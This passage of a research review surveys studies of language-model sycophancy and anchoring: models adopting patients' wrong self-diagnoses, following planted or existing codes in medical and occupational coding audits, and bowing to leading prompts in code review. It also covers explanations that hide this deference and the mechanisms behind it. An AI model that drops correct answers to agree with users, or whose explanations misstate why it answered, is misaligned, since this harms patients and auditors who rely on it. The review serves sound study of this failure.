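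Models can become more likely to confirm a diagnosis as the user grows more certain of it, even without stronger evidence. *When conviction outpaces evidence* used five-turn conversations about whether the user had adult ADHD. In one version the clinical evidence grew stronger from turn to turn, and in the other only the user's conviction did. Unsupported confirmations of the diagnosis rose from 4.9% to 33.3% of replies when only conviction grew, but from 4.2% to 7.6% when evidence grew. A broader measure of diagnostic overreach rose from 9.7% to 29.2% by the fourth turn and reached 38.2% at the fifth. The fifth message asked directly for confirmation, which could explain a late jump but not the earlier rise.

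*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports a similar decline in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which kept fewer of their correct diagnoses as pressure accumulated. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models with simulated patients who persistently demanded treatment they didn't need. The share of encounters in which a model agreed ranged from 0% to 100% across the models.

### Before or after the model has answered

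A false claim might do less harm once the model has already given the right answer, or it might do more. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested this with 500 consumer health questions and five open models. The user made the same false claim either in the first message or after the model had answered correctly. The researchers also varied three other factors:

- **The user's role:** a layperson, medical student, nurse or physician.
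- **The user's evidence:** none, one invented study, or invented guidelines and expert agreement.
- **The system prompt:** with or without the verified answer.

Each model answered every question ten times in each of the 48 combinations, for 1.2 million trials in total. Models endorsed the false claim in 6.99% of trials when it came after their own answer and in 2.53% when it came in the first message. The next table gives the effects of the other factors as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of endorsing the claim doubled, and a ratio below 1 means they fell.

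| Change | Claim in the first message | Claim after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician instead of layperson | 1.83 | 2.62 |
| Medical student instead of layperson | 1.91 | 2.19 |
| Nurse instead of layperson | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| One invented study instead of no evidence | 1.46 | 0.63 |
| Invented guidelines and experts instead of no evidence | 2.04 | 0.49 |
| No verified answer in the system prompt | 4.93 | 2.30 |

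Invented evidence in the first message made models more likely to endorse the false claim, but invented evidence in a later challenge made them less likely to. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model has to answer the question and judge the evidence together when both arrive at once, but can focus on the evidence when it comes later. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception, endorsing the claim more often when the later challenge cited one invented study (12.6%) than when it cited nothing (7.9%).

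The wording of the challenges may also have contributed. The later challenge ended with "Are you sure about your previous answer?" when it included no evidence, and with a request to reconsider when it did. The question draws attention to the model's possible error, so it may have caused some of the extra changes that the study attributes to the lack of evidence.

The comparison between early and late claims has a similar problem. In the first message, the user asked whether their understanding was correct, which invites a correction, whereas later the user told the model it was wrong. The scoring also differed, because in the later version a substantial retreat from a correct answer was enough to count as sycophancy. Ping and colleagues note that SycEval, a 2025 study using questions from the same collection, found more sycophancy when the false claim came first. So whether an earlier answer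 protects a model from sycophancy seems to depend on how the user challenges it.

The effect of the roles is hard to interpret for the same reason. The medical student cited coursework and the nurse cited clinical experience, so the student's greater influence may come from the source cited rather than the job. Results varied more between questions than between models. Models endorsed 16.6% of false claims about epidemiology and risk factors, but between 1.8% and 5.5% in the other four categories. A benchmark with many epidemiology and risk-factor questions would therefore make any model look more sycophantic.

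### Patients who press a self-diagnosis

Patients who believe they have a particular diagnosis may also describe their illness in a way that supports it. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated this with 1,273 MedQA cases. GPT-4o-mini played a patient who either gave a balanced account or believed one of the wrong answers. The biased patient stressed the findings that fitted this belief and played down the others without omitting them. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four options.

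| Model | Accuracy, balanced patient | Accuracy, biased patient | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |

The conversation alone did little harm to accuracy. With a balanced patient, each model scored within 6 percentage points of its result on the original exam question. With the biased patient, ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo scored 25.0%, the score expected from guessing, but it was not guessing, because 81.0% of its errors matched the patient's belief. This means it chose the patient's diagnosis in about 61% of consultations. The same calculation gives about 16% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

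These losses combine the effects of the patient's opinion and the slanted history. A doctor who heard the same account might reasonably lean towards the patient's diagnosis, so some of the shift towards it may not be sycophancy. Manoranjan and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model the full case before the patient expresses a belief. The six models in the table are also old. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, lost only 2.1 points when it conducted the consultations itself, and the researchers then tested it as a separate judge for the weaker models.

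### Keeping a first answer when the findings change

A model that never changed its answer would score 100% on Resistance, but it would be dangerous because new findings often show that a first diagnosis was wrong. To measure this fault, researchers have to add evidence during the conversation instead of applying pressure.

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, had a model request findings one at a time and give a diagnosis after each request. Of 630 wrong diagnoses, 572 (91%) were still wrong at the next step. Even when the request had produced a new fact, 272 of 330 (82%) stayed wrong. The paper identifies the model as GPT-5.5 in one place and DeepSeek V3.2 in another.

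This is better explained by missing facts than by the model anchoring on its first answer, because each diagnosis came from a fresh prompt that did not contain the earlier ones. The model rarely obtained the facts it needed. A quarter of its requests repeated a fact it already had, and another 16% found nothing. When Ling added the single most useful missing fact, the model corrected its diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than when Ling added a comparison fact from the same case.

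*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) found similar evidence in cases where models had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early. When shown enough evidence to settle the case, but not their original answer, the models ranked the right diagnosis first in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, come closer to measuring the effect of the earlier answer itself. They split 1,035 cases into pieces and showed the pieces in sequence to 11 models. In one version, the model saw the question and options at the start, was told to wait until it had enough information, and could revise its answer later. In the other, it saw the question only at the end. The table shows results on MedQA for six models that almost always gave an answer.

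| Model | First answer | Final answer after revisions | Answer when asked only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Med42-v2-8B | 38.7% | 48.9% | 62.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% |

If models stuck to their early answers, their final answers would be worse than when they were asked only at the end. The top three models showed little or no loss. The two Med42 models, which have medical training, lost 11 and 14 points, and OLMo-2-7B lost 10. Asking early also showed the models the answer options from the start, so the early answer may not explain the whole loss.

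In the study, models gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns. Commercial models changed a wrong answer to a right one up to 10.6 times as often as the reverse. Capable models can therefore correct an early answer if the conversation continues. The greater danger is that a doctor or a program acts on the first answer before the rest of the evidence arrives.

A model may also identify the right kind of disease but fail to make the diagnosis specific enough. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found that the 32 models it tested tended to keep their initial level of diagnostic detail, even when later results identified a molecular subtype. The equivalent error in medical coding would be choosing a code from the right branch of the code hierarchy that is not specific enough.

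Early guesses can also limit what a model finds out. In *CLIMB*, GPT-5.6 interviewed simulated patients who could have several conditions. It asked more questions than a simple decision tree but learned less from each one. When patients had two equally severe conditions, GPT-5.6 found the second in 37% of cases if the opening symptoms belonged only to the first, and in 51% if some belonged to both. Even after twenty questions, it had found an average of 1.3 out of two conditions, or 1.9 out of four, and most of the diagnoses it had added were wrong. It also missed conditions when given the complete record at the start, so poor questioning explains only part of the failure.

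### What the simulations leave out

Real patients often object to a diagnosis for a reason. They may remember a symptom or mention that another doctor has already tested for the disease. When a simulation holds the evidence fixed, researchers can attribute a changed diagnosis to pressure, but they exclude the objections that ought to change it. Such simulations also restrict how the model can respond, whereas a doctor with an unconvinced patient can ask what worries them, examine them again or order a test.

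The simulated patients are unusually articulate and stubborn. One complains of "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve", and another believes they have "chronic frontal sinusitis with cutaneous fistula". Real patients use vaguer language, and their beliefs may weaken once a doctor explains the diagnosis. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* acknowledges that its firm self-diagnoses may overstate the effect in routine use. Manoranjan and colleagues exclude children under 12 and patients too ill to describe their own symptoms, whose histories would come from relatives or staff.

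The conversations are also short, usually three to five messages from the user, and they end while the patient is still objecting. These experiments don't show whether a model would return to its original diagnosis once the patient stopped objecting, or how often a patient would act on the changed one.

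## Suggested codes in medical, occupational and research coding, and in software review

Most systems that use a language model for coding split the work into steps, because the full coding scheme is too long for one prompt. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so an early wrong suggestion can affect every later step.

### From a note to a code

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KREL*, describe a typical ICD-10-CM coding system. The table lists its four steps and how a wrong diagnosis in the note could bias each one. The last column describes risks, not measured effects.

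| Step | What the system does | How a suggestion could bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract evidence | A language model picks out the conditions in the note and rewrites them as search queries | A diagnosis copied from an old note becomes a query like any other, and the word "possible" may drop out |
| Retrieve candidates | A program finds codes whose descriptions are close in meaning to each query | A query for the wrong diagnosis brings back that diagnosis and its neighbours |
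| Rerank | Another model scores the candidates, and the program keeps the best | The wrong diagnosis matches its own query well, so it ranks high |
| Choose or verify | A language model compares the remaining candidates with the note | The model sees only codes that survived the earlier steps, and may also see an existing code |

The last step can undo some of this damage because the model gets the whole note again and can reject every candidate for a query. But the system keeps codes that the model rates as "possible", so a weakly supported candidate can remain.

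Retrieval is particularly weak at handling exclusions. In the ISCO-88 index, the entry for an occupation also lists similar jobs that belong in other groups. Langezaal and colleagues point out that the search model probably can't distinguish the included jobs from the excluded ones, so a job title may retrieve a group whose entry explicitly excludes it. In medical coding, a note that a disease has been ruled out could cause the same problem.

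### The arithmetic of a shortlist

If the shortlist contains the right code 85% of the time, and the model picks that code 80% of the time when it is listed, accuracy is 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. Out of 1,000 cases, the model gets 680 right and picks the wrong code in 170 where the right one was listed. In the other 150, the right code is not on the list. Without a "none of these fits" option, all 150 become errors that look exactly like correct answers.

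If the model is given that option and uses it in 60% of the cases where the right code is missing, and mistakenly in 5% of those where it is present, about 133 cases go to a person. The model codes 646 correctly and about 222 wrongly, compared with 320 wrong before. The number of correct automatic codes falls slightly, while the number of errors falls much more.

OPERAG, the occupation coder built by Langezaal and colleagues, has two such narrowing steps. It retrieves the 30 index entries closest to a job description. Qwen3-14B, a small open reasoning model, cuts these to five, ranks them, and then chooses one. OPERAG repeats the ranking and the choice five times and takes a majority vote. The table shows how often the right code remained after each stage for the 36,062 job descriptions.

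| Stage | Right code still present | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 codes retrieved | 87.8% | 12.2 points |
| Five codes kept | 69.4% | 18.4 points |
| One code chosen | 42.6% | 26.8 points |

The right code was among the five candidates in 69.4% of cases, and OPERAG chose it in about 61% of those, for a final accuracy of 42.6%. The best earlier tool reached 26.0% on the same descriptions, and agreement between expert coders was not much higher than OPERAG's accuracy. In the remaining cases, about 31%, none of the five codes was right. OPERAG can fall back on a broader occupational group, but it keeps prompting the model until it gets a single code, so it never reports that nothing fits.

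Langezaal and colleagues give two reasons for reranking: long prompts tend to make models less accurate, and models favour options in certain positions, an effect described earlier. They cite other work for this position bias and do not test for it in OPERAG. Reranking would put the right code in the favoured position more often, but it wouldn't remove the bias.

The results are consistent with such a bias. The code ranked first was right 41.4% of the time, and the final choice raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. The model may usually take the first option, or it may repeat its earlier judgment because it follows the same coding rules in both steps. Shuffling the five codes before the final choice would help distinguish these explanations.

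Langezaal and colleagues use position bias to explain one failure. OPERAG correctly coded only 2.3% of "Directors and Chief Executives", usually placing them among general managers instead. But the two groups differ mainly in company size, which the descriptions rarely mention, so missing information explains most of this failure without any bias.

### Nearly right ICD codes

Yuan and colleagues tested how well models choose a code from a shortlist, separately from how well they search for candidates. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an outpatient note and a list that always included the right code along with related ones. When the list contained only *siblings*, codes with the same parent in the ICD tree, and showed descriptions without code numbers, the model chose correctly 88.3% of the time. Adding more distant relatives and neighbours from the index reduced this to 82.2%. Llama-3.1-8B, a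 much smaller model, chose correctly 23.1% of the time on the longer lists, though it was given code numbers as well as descriptions.

In the full system, the list comes from a model's first guess. This causes a form of anchoring even if the verifying model is unbiased, because a guess in the wrong branch of the tree produces a list of wrong codes. The next table uses F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of assigned codes that are right with the share of right codes found. The last column shows the score if the verifier always chose the right code when it was listed.

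| Model making the first guess | First guess | After verification | With perfect choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, with extra training on coding | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| PLM-ICD, an older specialised model | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |

Verification added about 5 points for the two weaker guessers and made almost no difference to the two stronger ones, although Yuan and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. Nearly all of the 16-point improvement they report for Haiku came from the extra training.

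Verification works best on the near misses it was designed for, where the correct code is a sibling or cousin of the first guess. In one case, the first guess was M25.561, pain in the right knee, but the patient's pain was in the left knee. The verifier found the correct code, M25.562, which is a sibling. In another case, the first guess was R78.71, an abnormal level of lead in the blood, and the correct code was R79.9, an unspecified abnormality of blood chemistry. The verifier changed the guess to R78.9, which is closer in meaning but still wrong. R79.9 is in a different category from the first guess, so it is neither a sibling nor a cousin.

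*Integrating Agentic AI to Automate ICD-10 Medical Coding* (Akkhawatthanakun, Narupiyakul and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler design, in which a language model accepts or rejects another system's codes. PLM-ICD proposed 15 codes for each of 19,801 hospital discharge summaries, and one of four language models removed those the summary did not support. Precision is the share of the remaining codes that were right. The last column multiplies precision by the number of codes kept, so it is approximate.

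| Model used as filter | Codes kept per summary | Precision | Right codes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 55.8% | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.0 | 37.0% | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 55.1% | 2.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 7.0 | 45.5% | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.9 | 52.6% | 4.2 |

Llama removed 73% of the wrong suggestions, which Akkhawatthanakun and colleagues present as a success, but it also removed about 74% of the right ones. Deleting codes at random would have left precision at about 55.8%, and no filter did better than that overall. They also contrast Llama's 55.1% with the 1.5% it scored when it wrote the codes itself, but most of that difference is due to PLM-ICD. The filters were more useful on summaries under 3,000 characters, probably because 15 codes were too many for a short summary. The better filters reached 50 to 60% there, compared with 18 to 25% for the unfiltered lists.

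These results suggest that models don't accept every code they see. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected nearly half, though the prompt asked it to remove unsupported codes. The prompt also included a sample response that kept two codes, and Qwen kept an average of 2.0. That may be a coincidence, but a sample response can also suggest an answer to the model.

### Experiments that plant a wrong label

No published experiment seems to have given a model a wrong billing or occupation code and measured how often the model adopts it. The closest is *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), which used 441 messages from a company's system for checking marketing campaigns. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. An older model had also labelled them and was right about half the time.

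The researchers had GPT-4.1 relabel the messages. For the 222 messages the older model had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time when it wasn't shown the old label and 11.3% when it was. It repeated the older model's mistake in 65.8% of cases when it wasn't shown the old label and in 81.5% when it was.

For the other 219 messages, which the older model had labelled correctly, the researchers planted a wrong label. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it chose the planted label 18.7% of the time, up from 11.4%. It switched to the planted label on 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly on its own. The prompt also described the message as a revision and gave an attempt number, so the label may not account for the whole effect. On the first group, however, calling the message a revision without showing the label made almost no difference.

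An uptake of 7 points above the base rate is much smaller than the 43 points that a bare false answer produced in GPT-5.4 on medical questions. This may be mainly because the old label appeared as background data about the message, whereas the medical prompts stated that an answer was correct.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect with scores. They showed eight models a random low score, presented as an earlier judge's rating of the same text. Seven then gave lower ratings. The largest drop was 0.71 points on a five-point scale, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

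Based on the diagnosis studies, a wrong ICD or ISCO code would probably also shift a model's answer. Models follow answers given without reasons, especially on hard questions, and coding is hard for them. A code left in a file also resembles the unattributed answers that GPT-5.4 often followed.

We can't infer the size of the effect in coding from those studies. A code in a database field is a weaker statement than "The correct answer is D", and existing codes are often right, so some movement towards them is justified. But a wrong code may share a parent category with the right one, which makes it harder to reject than most wrong options in an exam. A patient's record may also need several codes, and a list that looks complete might make a model less likely to add a missing one, an effect that single-answer exam questions can't measure.

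A direct test would not be difficult with the 207 outpatient notes that Yuan and colleagues have released, each coded by two experts. A researcher could run every note through a model with no existing code, the right code, a sibling of the right code and an unrelated code, and compare the answers.

### Leading prompts in software review

Software review provides a direct test in another profession. A *code smell* is a sign of poor design that makes a program harder to maintain, even if the program works. Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, tested for four of them:

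- Blob, a class (a unit of a program) that does too much
- Feature Envy, code that depends too heavily on another class
- Data Class, a class that holds data but does little with it
- Long Method, a single procedure that has grown too long

Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, rated the severity of each code smell in 175 pieces of code as none, minor, major or critical. According to the study, about 18% of the code contained the smell in question. The models first received a neutral prompt and then three leading ones. Each leading prompt included a different claim: that the code followed accepted design principles, that it had passed an automated checker with no warnings, or that the user was 100% confident it was clean.

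All three leading prompts also asked the model to answer "none", so the results mix sycophancy with obedience to an instruction. The claim about the checker usually had the strongest effect, but it also gave the model evidence, and a real checker result would deserve some weight.

The next table compares the leading prompts with an evidence-guided prompt designed to counter them. Recall is the share of real code smells that the model found. Ranges span the results for the three leading prompts.

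| Smell and model | Answers changed: leading | Answers changed: evidence-guided | Agreed with the claim: leading | Agreed with the claim: evidence-guided | Recall: leading | Recall: evidence-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob, Qwen | 47–51% | 16% | 90–95% | 43% | 3–6% | 56% |
| Blob, Llama | 43–48% | 13% | 85–92% | 38% | 18–37% | 43% |
| Feature Envy, Qwen | 73% | 20% | 100% | 45% | 0% | 39% |
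| Feature Envy, Llama | 66–70% | 18% | 94–99% | 40% | 0–36% | 59% |
| Data Class, Qwen | 62–64% | 46% | 89–95% | 23% | 2–4% | 35% |
| Data Class, Llama | 58–61% | 42% | 83–90% | 21% | 2–17% | 52% |
| Long Method, Qwen | 41–53% | 27% | 83–100% | 69% | 0–33% | 63% |
| Long Method, Llama | 38–50% | 22% | 79–96% | 61% | 4–58% | 56% |

The leading prompts clearly stopped the models from finding many real smells, but the agreement figures are not error rates. Fahad and colleagues define these figures, which they call "false alignment", as incorrect agreements with the prompt. But if 82% of the code was clean, incorrect agreements could not exceed 18%, so the figures must include cases where "none" was the right answer.

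Some of the changed answers were correct. Under every leading prompt, Qwen answered "none" for all the Feature Envy samples, and 73% of its answers had changed. It must therefore have reported the smell in 73% of the samples under the neutral prompt, though only 18% contained it. Most of the changes would then have removed false alarms, raising accuracy from at most 45% to about 82%, even though the model no longer found any smells. This estimate is rough, because the study's precision and recall figures imply that nearly half the samples had the smell, rather than 18%.

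The evidence-guided prompt quotes the user's claim and tells the model to treat it as unverified. The model then works through a checklist of structural signs and gives a rating of "none" if it finds no signs, "minor" for one or two weak ones, "major" for two or more clear ones and "critical" if most are present.

The remedy reduced the share of changed answers in every row, but by much less for Data Class. On that smell, the models disagreed with the user's claim in more than three quarters of cases, so they reported it far too often. Only 18% of Qwen's reports were right, about what random guessing would achieve if 18% of the code had the smell. On Long Method, Llama's recall was slightly higher under one of the leading prompts than under the remedy.

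The remedy also combines three changes, any of which could explain the improvement. It turns the instruction to answer "none" into a quotation, warns the model about it and adds the checklist. Fahad and colleagues don't report recall for the neutral prompt, so it is unclear whether the remedy works better than leaving out the user's claim.

The models' explanations did not reliably show whether they had followed the user. When the user claimed to be 100% confident, Qwen agreed with the user on every Feature Envy sample. Yet 99% of the wording that the study classified in Qwen's explanations was technical language about the code, and none of it expressed agreement with the user.

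### Audits that show the model the existing code

When a model is asked to check an existing code, it may agree partly because it was shown the code, and partly because it makes the same mistakes as whoever assigned it. An auditor may still take that agreement as evidence that the code is right.

The results of Kapetanovic and colleagues show both problems. Of every 100 wrong labels, GPT-4.1 disagreed with 34 when it couldn't see them and only 18 when it could. Suppose a hospital audits 1,000 codes, of which 100 are wrong, and the model agrees with all the right ones. At those rates, it would agree with 96.6% of the codes without seeing them and 98.2% if it saw them, although only 90% are right. The two agreement rates look similar, but if the model saw the codes, the audit would miss nearly half of the errors it could otherwise have found.

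Agreement can also be high by chance if most cases belong to one category. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score interviews with mathematics teachers without showing it any earlier scores. On one theme, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 93% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.20.

Hiding the existing labels doesn't always change agreement much. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), agreement on emotion labels was only slightly lower when people couldn't see the model's labels, though the work took about 50% longer.

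When coders work independently, somebody has to decide who is right if they disagree. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three people and five models independently label teachers' messages using a codebook with 72 categories. An expert then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had produced them. The overlap between two people's codes averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 between a person and a model. Yet the expert preferred the people's codes 51.5% of the time and the models' 48.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. An audit that treated every disagreement as the model's mistake would have rejected many codes that the expert preferred. The study relied on a single expert, but auditors could use the same method for billing codes.

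In medical billing, many near-miss codes are wrong only in the last character or two, which may record the side of the body or whether there was a complication. If an audit misses such errors, the hospital may bill the wrong amount. Random errors partly cancel out across many bills, but errors that favour better-paid codes do not, and a model that follows the existing codes will tend to approve them. Checking only the listed codes also can't reveal a missing one. Yuan and colleagues note that people find it easier to remove an unnecessary code than to notice an omission.

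In health statistics, the harm depends on how researchers use the codes. Langezaal and colleagues linked OPERAG's occupation codes to workplace hazards. Although 57% of the codes were wrong, OPERAG correctly classified whether a job involved a given hazard 90 to 99% of the time, because many wrong codes are linked to the same exposure as the right one. It was less accurate for jobs that involved a hazard. It classified about 2,360 (27%) of the 8,635 jobs with exposure to aromatic solvents as unexposed.

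If these solvents doubled the risk of a disease, a study with OPERAG's error rates would find that exposed workers had only about 1.7 times the risk of the others, assuming the errors are unrelated to who falls ill. OPERAG made these errors without anyone suggesting a code, but a second model that saw OPERAG's codes while checking them would probably leave many of the errors uncorrected.

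## Why models follow suggestions, and whether their reasoning shows it

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why a model moves towards an answer in its prompt. People may have rewarded agreement when they rated the model's replies during training. The model may have learned to treat the text it receives as reliable, since most prompts contain facts it needs. It may be copying words from the prompt. Or it may have too little knowledge of the case to keep its own answer. Several of these reasons can apply to the same model, but each leads to different expectations.

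| Explanation | Effect of the speaker | Effect of confidence and difficulty | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that favour agreement | Strongest for the user's own view | Even confident answers shift | The pull is just as strong before preference training |
| Prompt text treated as reliable | Any source works, and a credible one works best | Smaller when the model can check the claim | The speaker's credibility makes no difference |
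| Copying | None | Little | A paraphrase works as well as the answer's own words |
| Weak knowledge | None by itself | Larger on hard cases and unsure answers | Firmly known answers change as often as doubtful ones |

Some results from earlier sections help to choose between these explanations. Simple copying can't explain why GPT-5.4 followed answers from guidelines but nearly ignored answers from patients. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, a credible source had more influence than the user, which fits reliance on the prompt better than a tendency to please the user.

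### Do human ratings reward agreement?

The best-known evidence for the first explanation comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 describe how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people had preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, though no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

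A later paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), gives the ratings a smaller role. It examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets, and separated claims that deserved agreement from claims that didn't. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Correct factual claims | Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
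|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies being compared were most often equally agreeable. Raters in HH-RLHF mainly preferred agreement when the user was right, while voters in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred it most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Diagnosis is a factual question, so the Chatbot Arena votes are an imperfect guide to how raters would treat a mistaken diagnosis.

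Even a weak preference in the ratings can have a large effect, because training repeatedly pushes a model towards whatever they reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes this argument formally: if raters favour replies that accept the user's premise, the model that predicts their ratings can learn that agreement is good in general. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), adds that preference training can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the bias in the comparisons used to train it. If users in the training data are usually right, raters will have good reason to reward agreement, but the model may still learn to agree too readily.

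Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an automated judge instead of human ratings. When the judge's instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when they played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. A hospital assistant that stores notes about each doctor might therefore be easier to sway than the same model without them.

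### Tracing an opinion through the model

If ratings were the only cause, a model that has only learned to predict text should not lean towards a stated answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* by following the stated opinion through the model's internal steps.

In each layer of a language model, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the next word from the activity at the last token, so an opinion stated earlier in the prompt has to reach that position to affect the answer. The researchers used exam questions that a model answered correctly alone but got wrong after the user stated a wrong answer. They ran each question with and without the opinion, copied one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and checked whether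 the model then answered correctly. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion, to identify the heads that simply help select an answer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began reaching the last token at about layer 12, before the model began retrieving its answer at layer 17. The researchers selected only cases where the model answered wrongly, and replacing the output of four early attention heads cut the share of wrong answers from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, more heads were involved.

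Chen and colleagues then examined the version of Llama that had received no instruction or preference training. They replaced "I believe the answer is" with "The answer is", because this version has no stable representation of a user. Seven of its ten strongest opinion heads were also among the ten strongest in the finished model. Later training left the answer-selecting heads almost unchanged but more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest opinion heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 means that one head fully restores the original answer. These figures exaggerate the rise because the ten heads were chosen for being strongest after training. Across all the early heads, the fitted increase was about a third.

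Models therefore tend to follow suggestions even before they are trained on human ratings, probably because text that states an answer usually goes on to agree with it. Later training strengthens this tendency, but that training also teaches models to follow instructions, so human ratings may be only part of the cause.

The same study gives the best evidence that the models don't simply copy the user's words. In one version, the user's opinion described an answer without using any of its words, such as calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element" when hydrogen was the wrong answer. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before, and the description misled the models more often than stating the answer's letter did. None of the ten strongest opinion heads met the usual criteria for a head that copies repeated text. A head's output had little effect when the researchers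 moved it into an unrelated question, so the heads seem to carry a pointer to the option the user favoured rather than the answer itself.

Copying may still matter in some models. The open models that Lim and colleagues tested apparently favoured any option the prompt mentioned, even one that physicians had rejected.

An objection such as "Are you sure?" gives the model no answer to copy or point to. Six of the ten strongest early heads in Llama for this objection were different from those for objections that named an answer, and several of these carried the model's original correct answer, apparently suppressing it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found a related pattern: just before the model's second answer, some heads attended more to the user's disagreement and less to the earlier text. A model that resists a named wrong diagnosis may therefore still give way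 to vague doubt, as many did in the simulated consultations described earlier.

### The same search in a medical model

Those experiments used small, general models. In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) tested the medical model MedGemma-27B on the 1,273 questions from Schmidgall and colleagues. When they added a claim that most colleagues believed a particular wrong answer, the model switched from the right answer to that wrong one on 135 questions. For each of these questions, they recorded the model's internal activity at every layer with and without the claim and took the difference.

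The initial expectation was that a few specific features were responsible. A sparse autoencoder splits a layer's activity into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one idea. Switching off the features with the largest changes did not correct any of the answers. The overall direction of the change stayed stable from about layer 26 to layer 35, but the features that made it up varied. The 100 most affected features in layer 26 and the 100 most affected in layer 27 overlapped by only 33%.

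Shifting a whole layer's activity back worked better. It did almost nothing before layer 20 and worked best at layer 29, where it corrected 21.9% of the changed answers. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz call this layer a bottleneck, which seems too strong because nearly four fifths of the answers stayed wrong. The study tested only one wording of the suggestion. MedGemma had to reply with a single letter, so the results don't show how the suggestion affects written reasoning.

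The spread-out pattern in MedGemma doesn't necessarily contradict the four heads in Llama. Attention heads carry information through the model, and a few heads can deliver a signal that then spreads over many features.

### How much does weak knowledge explain?

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually adopted suggested wrong answers more often on questions they had first got wrong than on questions they had first got right. The suggestion was never the model's own first answer. When a user made the suggestion and the model reasoned before answering, o3-mini adopted it on 7.0% of the questions it had first got wrong and 1.3% of those it had got right. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 45.3% and 17.2%. The rate was higher for wrong first answers in 23 of 24 comparisons across six models, two kinds of speaker, and answers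 with and without reasoning.

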